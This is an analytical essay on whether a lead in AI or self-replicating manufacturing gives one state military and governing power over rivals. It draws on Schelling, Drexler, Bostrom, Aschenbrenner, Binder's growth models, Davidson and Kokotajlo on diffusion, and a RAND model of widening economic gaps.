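# Whether a technological lead translates into military and governing advantage

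## What would it mean for a technological lead to become power?

A technological lead is the months or years during which one actor has a capability that its closest rival lacks. Governments pay heavily for such leads, and writers on strategy and on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what governments get for the money. For example, state A might be able to build factories whose machines make more of the same machines a year before state B, its closest rival, can do so. What could A make B do in that year, and how much of that would last afterward?

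Such factories are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military ends, so a plant that makes tractors can also make missiles. Self-replicating manufacturing is the general term for production systems that can make most or all of their own machines. It covers robot factories and hypothetical molecular assemblers, which would build products out of individual molecules. No general self-replicating factory exists. Factories today use machines to make machines, but they all depend on outside suppliers for chips, materials and much else.

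A lead is a length of time, and the capability gap it produces, meaning the difference in what two actors can do at one moment, also depends on how fast the technology moves. Suppose that A's output doubles every *d* months and that B follows the same path *L* months later. Once B has started, A's output is 2^(*L*/*d*) times B's. With a lead of twelve months, A has about 1.4 times B's output if the doubling time is two years, 16 times if it is three months, and 4,096 times if it is one month. The formula leaves out theft, trade and shortages of ore or energy. If A's growth runs into a ceiling that B can reach too, B closes the gap a year after A reaches it.

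### Winning, deterring, compelling, governing

People who say that a technological lead brings "power" may mean different things. If A leads B, A could defeat B's forces in battle. It could deter B, keeping it from doing something it would otherwise do. It could compel B to change course, say by giving up territory or shutting down its factory programme. Or it could govern B's people, making rules for them and enforcing those rules year after year.

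In 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why success at one of these does not carry over to the rest. He wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that taking and holding things by force depends on the other side's strength, and that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion means threatening harm to make an opponent act or refrain from acting. Because the opponent chooses whether to comply, the side making the threat has to know what the opponent values, and the opponent has to believe that giving in will spare it. Schelling wrote, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." An army can drive the staff out of a power station by force alone, but it needs something else to make them come back and run it.

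Deterrence and compellence (Schelling's word for a threat meant to make someone act) differ in who has to move first. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compared deterrence to parking a car across a road. The driver who parks it only has to wait, and the other driver decides whether to collide. To compel, one has to start something that stops only when the opponent complies. This requires a definition of how much compliance is enough and a deadline, since the opponent could otherwise delay forever. A very large threat may even work poorly for compellence, because people don't quite believe that someone will throw a big bomb unless they move, and once he has thrown it the damage is done.

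Coercing State B is harder when B knows roughly when State A's lead will end, because B's easiest response is to delay. A would also have trouble reassuring B, since, as Schelling pointed out, it is hard to prove in advance that you won't demand more once the first demand is met. If A demanded that B dismantle its factory programme, B would have to give up what could protect it against the next demand.

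Compellence can work without a threat of battle, though, when one side depends on the other. Schelling's example is from June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and the French withdrew. A lead in manufacturing could give A a similar hold over B, provided B had come to rely on A's goods.

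### From lead to rule

For a lead in manufacturing to end in the government of a rival's people, A has to get through four conversions.

1. **Lead to output.** The factories must multiply and produce in quantity before B's do.
2. **Output to fielded force.** The products must become effectors, a term for anything that acts on the world on its owner's behalf, such as a missile, a drone, a soldier or a police officer. They have to be in the right place, with fuel, targets and someone or something to direct them.
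3. **Force to concession.** B's leaders must conclude that yielding is better than fighting, stalling or striking first.
4. **Concession to rule.** A must acquire governing power, the ability to make and enforce rules over a population over time. That takes administrators and police, or machines that can replace them, along with surveillance, the systematic watching of what people do and say.

A failure at any step stops a technological lead from becoming power. A hundredfold advantage in output is of little use in a war if none of that output can reach the enemy. Some aims need fewer steps. Deterrence requires only a believable force, and a leader bent on extermination or expulsion needs no concession from anyone.

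Build-up, fielding and bargaining must all fit within *L*, so if they happen one after another, their durations must add up to less than *L*. If A's factories need six months to multiply, for example, a twelve-month lead leaves six months for making weapons, deploying them and extracting a surrender. Running the stages in parallel would save time. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by copying, trade, theft, independent invention or publication, would shorten *L*. Rule, however, has to last longer than *L*, so A must use its lead either to stop B's programme permanently or to establish control that survives B's people getting the same machines.

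### The claim that a short lead can be decisive

The strong claim goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. In chapter 11, reissued in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he considered a state that is first to build replicating assemblers, molecular machines that can make almost anything from common materials, including copies of themselves.

Drexler argued that assemblers could become abundant within days because they copy themselves. They can make almost anything, so their owner could begin by making existing weapons from better materials. And because they work with atoms, which are standard and well understood, engineers could design new weapons before the first assembler existed and build them as soon as it did. Drexler called this design-ahead. He concluded that the state that made the breakthrough "could rapidly create a decisive military force",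 if not overnight then with unprecedented speed.

The argument that a technological lead becomes power depends heavily on design-ahead, which removes the years that normally pass between a new manufacturing process and the weapons it makes possible. But design-ahead would also help the follower. B's engineers can build up their own library of designs while they wait for an assembler, and once they have one, they don't need to repeat A's year of invention.

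Drexler also made a claim about governing, which many later writers on military advantage leave aside. He observed that a nuclear bomb can only blast things, and that even the most ruthless police have no use for one. But a state with both assemblers and AI could fill people's surroundings with miniature listening devices and use machines to monitor them. It could also replace the workers on whom every state has so far depended, and so no longer need its people. This part of the argument requires very capable AI as well as assemblers.

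Whether anyone can build molecular assemblers remains in dispute. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley declared them impossible, and he and Drexler debated the question in print in 2003. Drexler, who has a stake in the dispute, says Smalley refuted only the popular picture of runaway "nanobots". By then Drexler had given up tiny free-standing replicators in favour of desktop factories, and he expects a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the desktop-factory proposal in 2006. It found that attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments.

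*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) addresses a different objection, that assemblers would make nothing of great value that improved conventional methods could not. If that is right, Drexler's argument can no longer rely on superior materials, but it can still rely on fast production, and a sudden large supply of ordinary missiles could still give a military advantage. Robot factories don't need molecular assembly, though how fast they could double is a separate question.

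In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a decisive strategic advantage. Under the definition quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, an actor has this advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition sets a very high bar, but an actor can meet it without using its power, and the other advantages could include money, allies or luck. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on its setting, since a technology that would have enabled world domination in the year 1000 might not do so now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. State A could therefore be able to destroy B and still be far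 from having a decisive strategic advantage.

The best-known recent version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds, and imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would amount to twenty or thirty years of progress. He sees a gap of that size between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground fighting lasted a hundred hours.

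At the same rate, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner's further claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", therefore depends on a condition he states, a rapid intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to improve AI systems so quickly that a few months separate roughly human-level machines from much superhuman ones. He thinks the leader might not then have to wait for mass production. It could shut down opposing militaries by hacking, or threaten enemy leaders and their families with fairly small drone swarms. Robot factories would be a slower, larger-scale route, producing billions of drones and enough missile interceptors, he believes, to help overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows how much friction would slow all this, but he argues that the leader needs only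 a large enough gap, not godlike abilities.

### The claim that it will not be enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls Aschenbrenner's position the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. It contrasts this with other views, including a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else. Such sceptics can accept that the leader will be rich and well armed while doubting that it could dominate everyone else. The paper also notes that even a winner might not be able to keep its own state stable.

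One doubt is that rivals will respond to a lead. In a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, Gubrud described the assumption of unilateral advantage as a common fallacy in writing about future weapons. He had in mind documents such as *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1996 Pentagon pamphlet that promised "Full Spectrum Dominance". Mateusz applies the point to an American race for decisive AI, to which China might respond by launching a matching programme, trying to hinder the American one or, in the extreme, attacking before it succeeded.

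Mateusz also argues that being much stronger is not enough to subjugate a weaker country. The United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to change a government or help its preferred side win, and he counts all three wars as abject failures. Iraq fits this claim poorly, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government it targeted. The three wars do support the narrower claim that superiority in battle did not by itself bring governing power. Mateusz also sets a demanding standard, because he asks whether a leader could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. A leader that did not care about that harm would have a lower standard to meet.

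Diffusion may also prevent a technological lead from becoming power. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, set out this argument in order to answer it. On the sceptics' view, sudden jumps in capability are very rare. Growth is continuous and spread over many projects, techniques spread through trade and theft, and coalitions form against the leader. Their model is the Industrial Revolution. Power did concentrate in a few leading nations, as Kokotajlo grants in the AI Impacts version of the essay, but there were always several of them and they kept each other in check. Industrial nations a few years apart could balance one another, while peoples who were generations behind often ended up as colonies. B is only a year behind, so the precedent favours it, unless progress becomes so fast that one year brings as much change as generations did then.

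The remaining doubt concerns complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter. He noted that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. These figures count mainly against companies and small groups, because a state starts from a far larger base. Christiano also argued that war takes large investments in personnel and equipment, and that AI seemed better suited to production than to fighting. This argument applies to states too. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. He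 agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

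## How much extra output does a short head start in self-replicating manufacturing give?

Christiano thought that a company would start too small to overtake the world's militaries, and starting size matters between states as well. With a doubling time of *d*, a lead of *L* gives State A 2^(*L*/*d*) times State B's output only if both start from the same base, meaning the capacity of the first machines they can set to copying themselves. Call the two bases *K*A and *K*B. After *t* months A has *K*A × 2^(*t*/*d*) and B has *K*B × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*), so A's advantage in new capacity is:

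**A's capacity / B's capacity = (*K*A / *K*B) × 2^(*L*/*d*)**

A has all the new capacity until B starts. After that, the ratio of A's new capacity to B's does not depend on the date *t*, as long as both sides grow at the same rate, although the absolute difference keeps doubling.

| Doubling time | Six-month lead, equal bases | Two-year lead, equal bases | Two-year lead, B has three times A's base |
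|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times | 2 times | 0.7 times |
| One year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Four months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 21 times |
| One month | 64 times | 16.8 million times | 5.6 million times |

A rival that begins with three times A's capacity has a head start of about 1.6 doublings. If capacity doubles yearly, that cancels 19 months of A's lead, but if it doubles monthly, it cancels only about seven weeks. The figures in the millions assume uninterrupted doubling and are not forecasts. A thousand robots doubling monthly for two years would become nearly 17 billion, and A would run short of energy or ore well before that.

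The formula also leaves out the factories both states already have. If A's replicating sector starts at 1% of its existing industry, it needs about 6.6 doublings to match that industry. If the two states are otherwise equal, the new sector doubles every year and A has a two-year lead, then on the day B starts, A has four times B's new capacity but only about 3% more total output (1.04 against 1.01 times the original level). A's lead in total output reaches 60% about 6.6 years after A starts, when B has had the technology for about four and a half years. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead would put A about 60% ahead on the day B started.

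### Estimating the doubling time

Nobody has been able to measure *d*. The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder asked how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and nothing else about production changed. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he does not think current systems are close to it.

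Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. The latest full set describes 2017, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Together, the tables show what is needed to make each product. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. However, Binder is applying the method to an economy that has never existed, while Leontief's projection was for one much like the economy he had measured.

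He then replaces the workers with robots whose AI runs in data centres. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), prices a robot body at $30,000. Working nearly around the clock, a robot would do about $260,000 worth of labour a year at $30 an hour, and so pay for itself in six weeks. Robot bodies and data centres together cost about 2% of output.

The last step uses a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it puts everything it makes back into production. In Binder's version, each sector's output has to satisfy

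***x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx***

Here *x* is the list of sector outputs, *Ax* the goods that production uses up, *Dx* the replacements for worn-out equipment and buildings, and *gKx* the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate *g*. Consumers and foreign buyers get nothing. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*. For example, if there were only one industry, and $100 of its machines could make $56 of additional machines a year after paying for materials and wear, *g* would be 0.56. With continuous reinvestment, the stock of machines would double every 1.2 years.

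That happens to be Binder's own central figure when plants keep their present hours. Running them day and night shortens the doubling time to about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, it rises to 2.1 years at present hours. Construction delays matter too, since a half-built factory makes nothing. Even if buildings take two years to become useful and equipment six months, the economy doubles in about a year and a half with plants running around the clock. Reinvesting only half of output stretches the doubling time to 20 months. Coarser tables for 16 industrial countries average 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. (Binder leaves out Britain and Ireland because their data look unreliable.)

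An economy that can manufacture its own workers would grow quickly because it could reinvest nearly all of its output. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

### The slow start

Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That follows from the formula if both economies start from the same base and double every year, but it describes economies that have already reorganized around making machines that make more machines. In such an economy, construction would supply about a fifth of output and machinery 17%, compared with 5% and 1% in the United States today.

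The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the transition from today's economy to self-replicating manufacturing. In a simple version, investors pay for a small autonomous sector out of the existing economy, and that sector then reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of national output each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. Existing industry can therefore speed up a small sector's growth considerably at first, but the sector itself must still double several times.

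Binder's fuller model has 71 sectors and keeps people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth needs. Output of electricity and other utilities, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and roughly another two to double again, because power plants are expensive and the sector is already large. The first doubling takes more than two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can.

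A two-year lead is therefore less impressive than the fourfold figure suggests. In one of Binder's middle cases, with half of output saved and a half-year construction delay, utilities output doubles after 4.3 years and quadruples after 6.6. If A and B follow that path two years apart, A has slightly less than twice B's energy output 6.6 years after A starts. An early advantage in machinery and metals could still matter for weapons, but the model puts those goods into new factories, so A would have to slow its growth to use them for anything else.

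Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder's tables don't show when, or whether, machines will be able to do all the work in them.

Another objection is that returns may diminish. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises several models of explosive growth because their results depend on α, the exponent that relates output to inputs. If α is exactly 1, doubling the inputs doubles the output and growth can continue at the same rate, but if α is even slightly lower, growth eventually fades. Binder's equation also sets α to 1, since it assumes that twice as many machines make twice as many goods. However, a slightly lower α would make little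 difference over the length of a lead. At an α of 0.95, growth would be only 13% slower after four doublings.

Scarce resources could slow growth more. Binder finds that if all mining and drilling needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise from under a year to about four years. Most of that increase comes from oil and gas. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and he estimates that switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

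### Why later doublings might be much faster

Today's factories are suited to human workers and low interest rates, so their owners have reason to change them once labour is cheap and fast growth is possible. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices, drivers' cabs and personnel departments from the inputs to production, brings average plants closer to the standard of the best, and uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also lets the model choose among production methods going back to 1947, some of which used more labour but less machinery. With these changes, his central range for the doubling time is four to eight months. This assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself, but Binder acknowledges that several of the adjustments rest on uncertain estimates.

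At these speeds, construction delays become the main limit on growth. Suppose each machine produces new machines at rate *a*, and each new machine takes time *τ* to install. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*). If *a* is 2 per year and there is no delay, capacity doubles in about four months. With a six-month delay, it doubles in just over seven. Doubling the machines' productivity would then raise the growth rate by only 50%, cutting the doubling time to about five months. Beyond a certain point, A would gain more from faster building and installation than from better machines.

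Davidson and Hadshar expect bigger changes in the speed of growth. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they divide growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through sensors and real-time advice. They multiply factors of about 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for people moving from desk jobs into manual work, and round the result to a tenfold rise in physical output. This stage needs no robots, but it needs people who will take instructions from a machine all day, and it favours a state with a large workforce. A tenfold rise equals 3.3 doublings, so a follower that reached this stage quickly could close a good deal of the gap before anyone had a self-running robot factory.

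Forethought uses two rough methods to estimate that the first doubling of robots in robot factories would take about a year. The first starts from US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital. That suggests a two-year doubling time, which better management by AI might cut to a year or less. The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would take five months. The need to build new factories as well raises that to one or two years, and savings on human planning and supervision bring it back to about one. Binder suggested the first method, so the agreement between Forethought and Binder is less reassuring than it looks. The note's appendix ends with a looser estimate, that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

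After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. From the experience of other industries, they think it would take between one and five doublings of the robot stock for the growth rate itself to double, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole. A fixed lead is then worth more as time goes on. Say that A and B follow the same path a year apart, and that the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every third doubling. When A has completed three doublings, it has twice B's capacity. After six it has four times as much, and after nine about eleven times. The lead in months has not changed at all. (Whether the leader would also begin to grow faster than its rival is a separate matter.)

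The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines double in number in days or weeks. The evidence is mostly biological. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days in good conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Depending on the curve, this gives a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, and the last result shows that such an extrapolation can settle little. Flies prove that something with a brain can reproduce in days, but they feed on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to build chip plants.

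### One missing part

Closure is the share of a production system's parts and inputs that it can make itself. Even at 99% closure, the supply of the remaining 1% can limit how fast the system makes everything else.

Suppose A's factories make every part of a robot except its chips, which A buys abroad. Foreign suppliers will sell it enough chips for a million robots a year. A starts with 100,000 robots and doubles the number every year. For four years the limit makes no difference, and A ends the fourth year with 1.6 million robots. In the fifth year it needs chips for another 1.6 million but gets enough for only a million. From then on its stock grows by a million a year, however fast the rest of the system could run. After ten years it has 7.6 million robots. Continued doubling would have given it 102 million. A shorter doubling time would only bring A to the limit sooner. If the suppliers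 are B's allies, they could stop selling altogether.

A could stockpile chips, redesign its robots to use simpler ones, or build its own chip plants. Building the plants would raise closure, the share of its own parts that the manufacturing system can make, but it would use up some of A's lead time.

Binder's main calculation assumes full closure, meaning that the economy does not trade and must produce everything it needs. Readers questioned this in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One thought it plausible that advanced semiconductors would be the main bottleneck, because such a complex industry might be hard to expand quickly at any price. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the capital required, and that a bigger chip sector can make up for long lead times. He conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck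 could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is possible because, for most industries, he takes capital per dollar of output from figures for about 70 broad groups, so a chip plant gets the average of its group. Another commenter suggested that the most advanced chips, which need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, might be hard to scale up while older types would not be.

An input's small share of cost is weak evidence that it won't be a bottleneck. In the example above, the chips could make up 1% of the robot's price and still limit A to a million robots a year. Spending more would help only if it could buy more chips within the time available.

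Human labour can also be the missing input. Binder considers a case in which machines can do all but one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That allows a little over four doublings, enough for most of the leads considered here. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task, which few could if it were something like chip design.

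### Yudkowsky and Hanson on self-sufficiency

In *Total Nano Domination*, part of a 2008 exchange in his collected debate with Hanson and colleagues, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would spread gradually across many countries, as computing had, or let one group get far ahead of the rest of the world. A firm that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, so it depends on others for most improvements in its supplies. A molecular factory that could make its own parts and solar cells would not have that dependence. Its owner could reinvest every gain in the factory's own production, and even a week's lead might be enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

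Yudkowsky qualified this heavily. MinibearRex's (2012) summary of the essay says that a small advantage in nanotechnology might not be enough to take over the world, but that using it to get well ahead in replicating machines could bring extraordinary power very fast. Whoever had replicators would still need time to design weapons and a means of governing, unless someone had already published working designs. Yudkowsky also pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip. If 25 countries were moving through those stages together, there might be no point at which one had self-replication and the rest had nothing. He was therefore willing to believe in a gradual transition, though he thought races would become less stable as producers took over more of their own supply chains.

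The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2008 with excerpts from his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), in which he complained that futurists keep imagining small, self-sufficient units, when "it is the worldwide division of labor that has made us humans rich". Drexler's molecular factories would need to automate everything in a single device, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which Hanson thought required far better AI than anyone had. He accepted that small isolated producers were becoming more capable, but he expected producers that trade to stay well ahead because they were improving too.

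*Next Big Thing*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Hanson as accepting that once machines can do almost all human tasks, the economy could, under simple models, double in a month, a week or less. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one group could have that growth to itself.

Binder's tables give Hanson some support. With present methods, machines that make machines need steel, construction, power, electronics and hundreds of other industries, far more than a laboratory or a single company could own. Hanson's objection is weaker against a large state or an alliance, which already has most of those industries and could try to build the rest, but doing without foreign suppliers would still put it at a disadvantage. B could keep trading with everyone else. If its partners' factories brought its industrial base to three times A's, a two-year lead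 at a one-year doubling time would leave A with a third more new capacity than B, instead of four times as much.

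## Does an economic lead between rivals grow or fade?

The ratio of State A's capacity to State B's stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate. It rises only if A, being larger or more advanced, also grows faster, and it falls if B grows faster, most likely by copying A.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become nearly the whole world economy without attacking anyone. He calls the paper speculative and tentative. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests its output in machine labour grows at a steady rate. Davidson thinks growth would instead keep accelerating, because such reinvestment would combine with feedback that economies already have, such as more output paying for more research. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to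 speed up growth much.

His illustration uses the equation

***Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)**

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose A starts with an output of 2 and grows at 10% a year, while B starts with 1 and grows at 5%. After five years A has three times B's output, after eight years six times, and after nine years eleven times. In the tenth year the formula gives A infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. Meanwhile B, always ten years behind, only reaches A's starting size in year ten.

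Countries that trade benefit from one another's size, so a large trading bloc grows faster than a small one. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

Davidson finds it plausible that a leader in AI would get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if US output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since the US share is already about a quarter and can't itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

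No country makes everything it needs, though. If the United States lost access to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson answers that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell to a third, a state with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But its share stays the same only if the damage is equal. If a state with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses half, the two sides end up equal.

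The members of a winning bloc might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same period. He regards a company outgrowing the world as unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He later judged it more likely because he came to think the relevant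 AI would be more capable than AGI.

Even a country with 90% of world output could lose its position if it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources. This argument is speculative because it concerns machines that nobody has built.

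### How fast can the follower copy?

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, and Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how the model's performance rose with the computing spent on each answer. Davidson says that the graph alone helped others build similar systems. It would also be hard to stop a rival from getting hold of a robot and taking it apart.

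Companies in the leading country would have good reason to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by having its systems direct German workers in German factories. The first robots that build robots might then be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably do this, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending its export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

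Kokotajlo is more confident that a leader can keep its discoveries to itself. His 2019 essay describes a simple model in which projects publish some innovations and hoard others. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, project A hoards 12 and project B hoards 10. After three years, A can use 336 innovations and B 330. A's advantage grows by two innovations a year even though A produces only a small part of the total. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the gap widens faster.

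During the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to keep its machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs took the blueprints and expertise out anyway. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does, and that if AI makes research 10 to 100 times faster, people will still leak and spy at roughly the old pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. If research ran ten times faster, a four-year delay would equal forty years of progress at the ordinary pace.

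Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress were gradual. That number deserves little weight, because he later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake". His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* also lists lost revenue as a drawback of hoarding, since a project that doesn't sell its innovations may lose to projects that do.

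The argument about leaks doesn't depend on the 30%, and Kokotajlo extended it in a reply to Davidson. He argued that once AI systems do the research, few or no people will hold the sensitive knowledge, so leaks and spying should fall sharply. Engineers abroad could still buy a new robot and take it apart, but by the time they had copied it, the leader would have moved on to newer technology. Davidson answered that selling and publishing probably spread more technology than spying does, and that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing.

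That answer requires the follower to have good AI too. Davidson accepted that a follower whose AI was six months behind during an intelligence explosion might well copy too slowly. But he expects the explosion to level off. The follower would then get AI about as good as the leader's and could use it during the years that factories need to multiply. Kokotajlo expects factories to multiply so fast that the leader will already have more than half of the useful capacity by then. If the first doubling of robot factories takes about a year, as Forethought and Binder estimate, six months would raise A's capacity by only about 40%, which supports Davidson's view. A doubling time of a few weeks would support Kokotajlo's.

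### RAND's equations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the forces that widen a lead together with those that close it. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback makes a lead grow by itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. A state that is far ahead doesn't have this advantage if its lead is shrinking.

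Sytsma assumes that AI can replace any human worker, and he tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- Δ*x*, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive each side's technology is.
- Δ*z*, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy.
- Δ*h*, the hardware gap, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

He measures the gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. With a prime for the change per year, the equations are:

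**Δ*x*′ = φ + λx·Δ*x* + β·min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)**

**Δ*z*′ = ξ + ρ·Δ*x* + λz·Δ*z* − τ·max(0, Δ*z* − Δ*h*)**

**Δ*h*′ = ψ + μ·Δ*y* + λh·Δ*h***

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start. They last for a set number of months and then fade.

In the first equation, β is how much an economy learns from the AI use its hardware can support. If λx is negative, copying closes the technology gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap compounds, as it might if better AI helped its owner make still better AI.

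In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use (ρ), the follower catches up in adoption (λz), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). In the third, the richer side can afford more hardware (μ), while the follower catches up by building its own (λh). Δ*y* is the gap in income per person. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, Δ*y* is Δ*x* + Δ*z*.

Once the head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gap between the two sides grows if

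**βρ > λx·λz**

The left side is the strength of a loop in which AI use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. When both λs are negative, the right side is the strength of copying and catching up. Sytsma always makes λz negative, so if λx is positive, the right side is negative and the lead grows however weak the loop is.

The two cases below show how close the two outcomes can be. In both, A's head start leaves it 28% ahead in technology and deployment, a gap of 0.25 in each, and copying and catching up reduce each gap by 20% a year. Only the strength of the loop differs, and all the values are within the ranges that Sytsma used.

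| | The lead fades | The lead grows |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.2 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.1 each | 0.3 each |
| βρ against λx·λz | 0.01 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.04 |
| A's income per person at the start | 1.65 times B's | 1.65 times B's |
| After 10 years | 1.2 times | 3.9 times |
| After 20 years | 1.07 times | 40 times |

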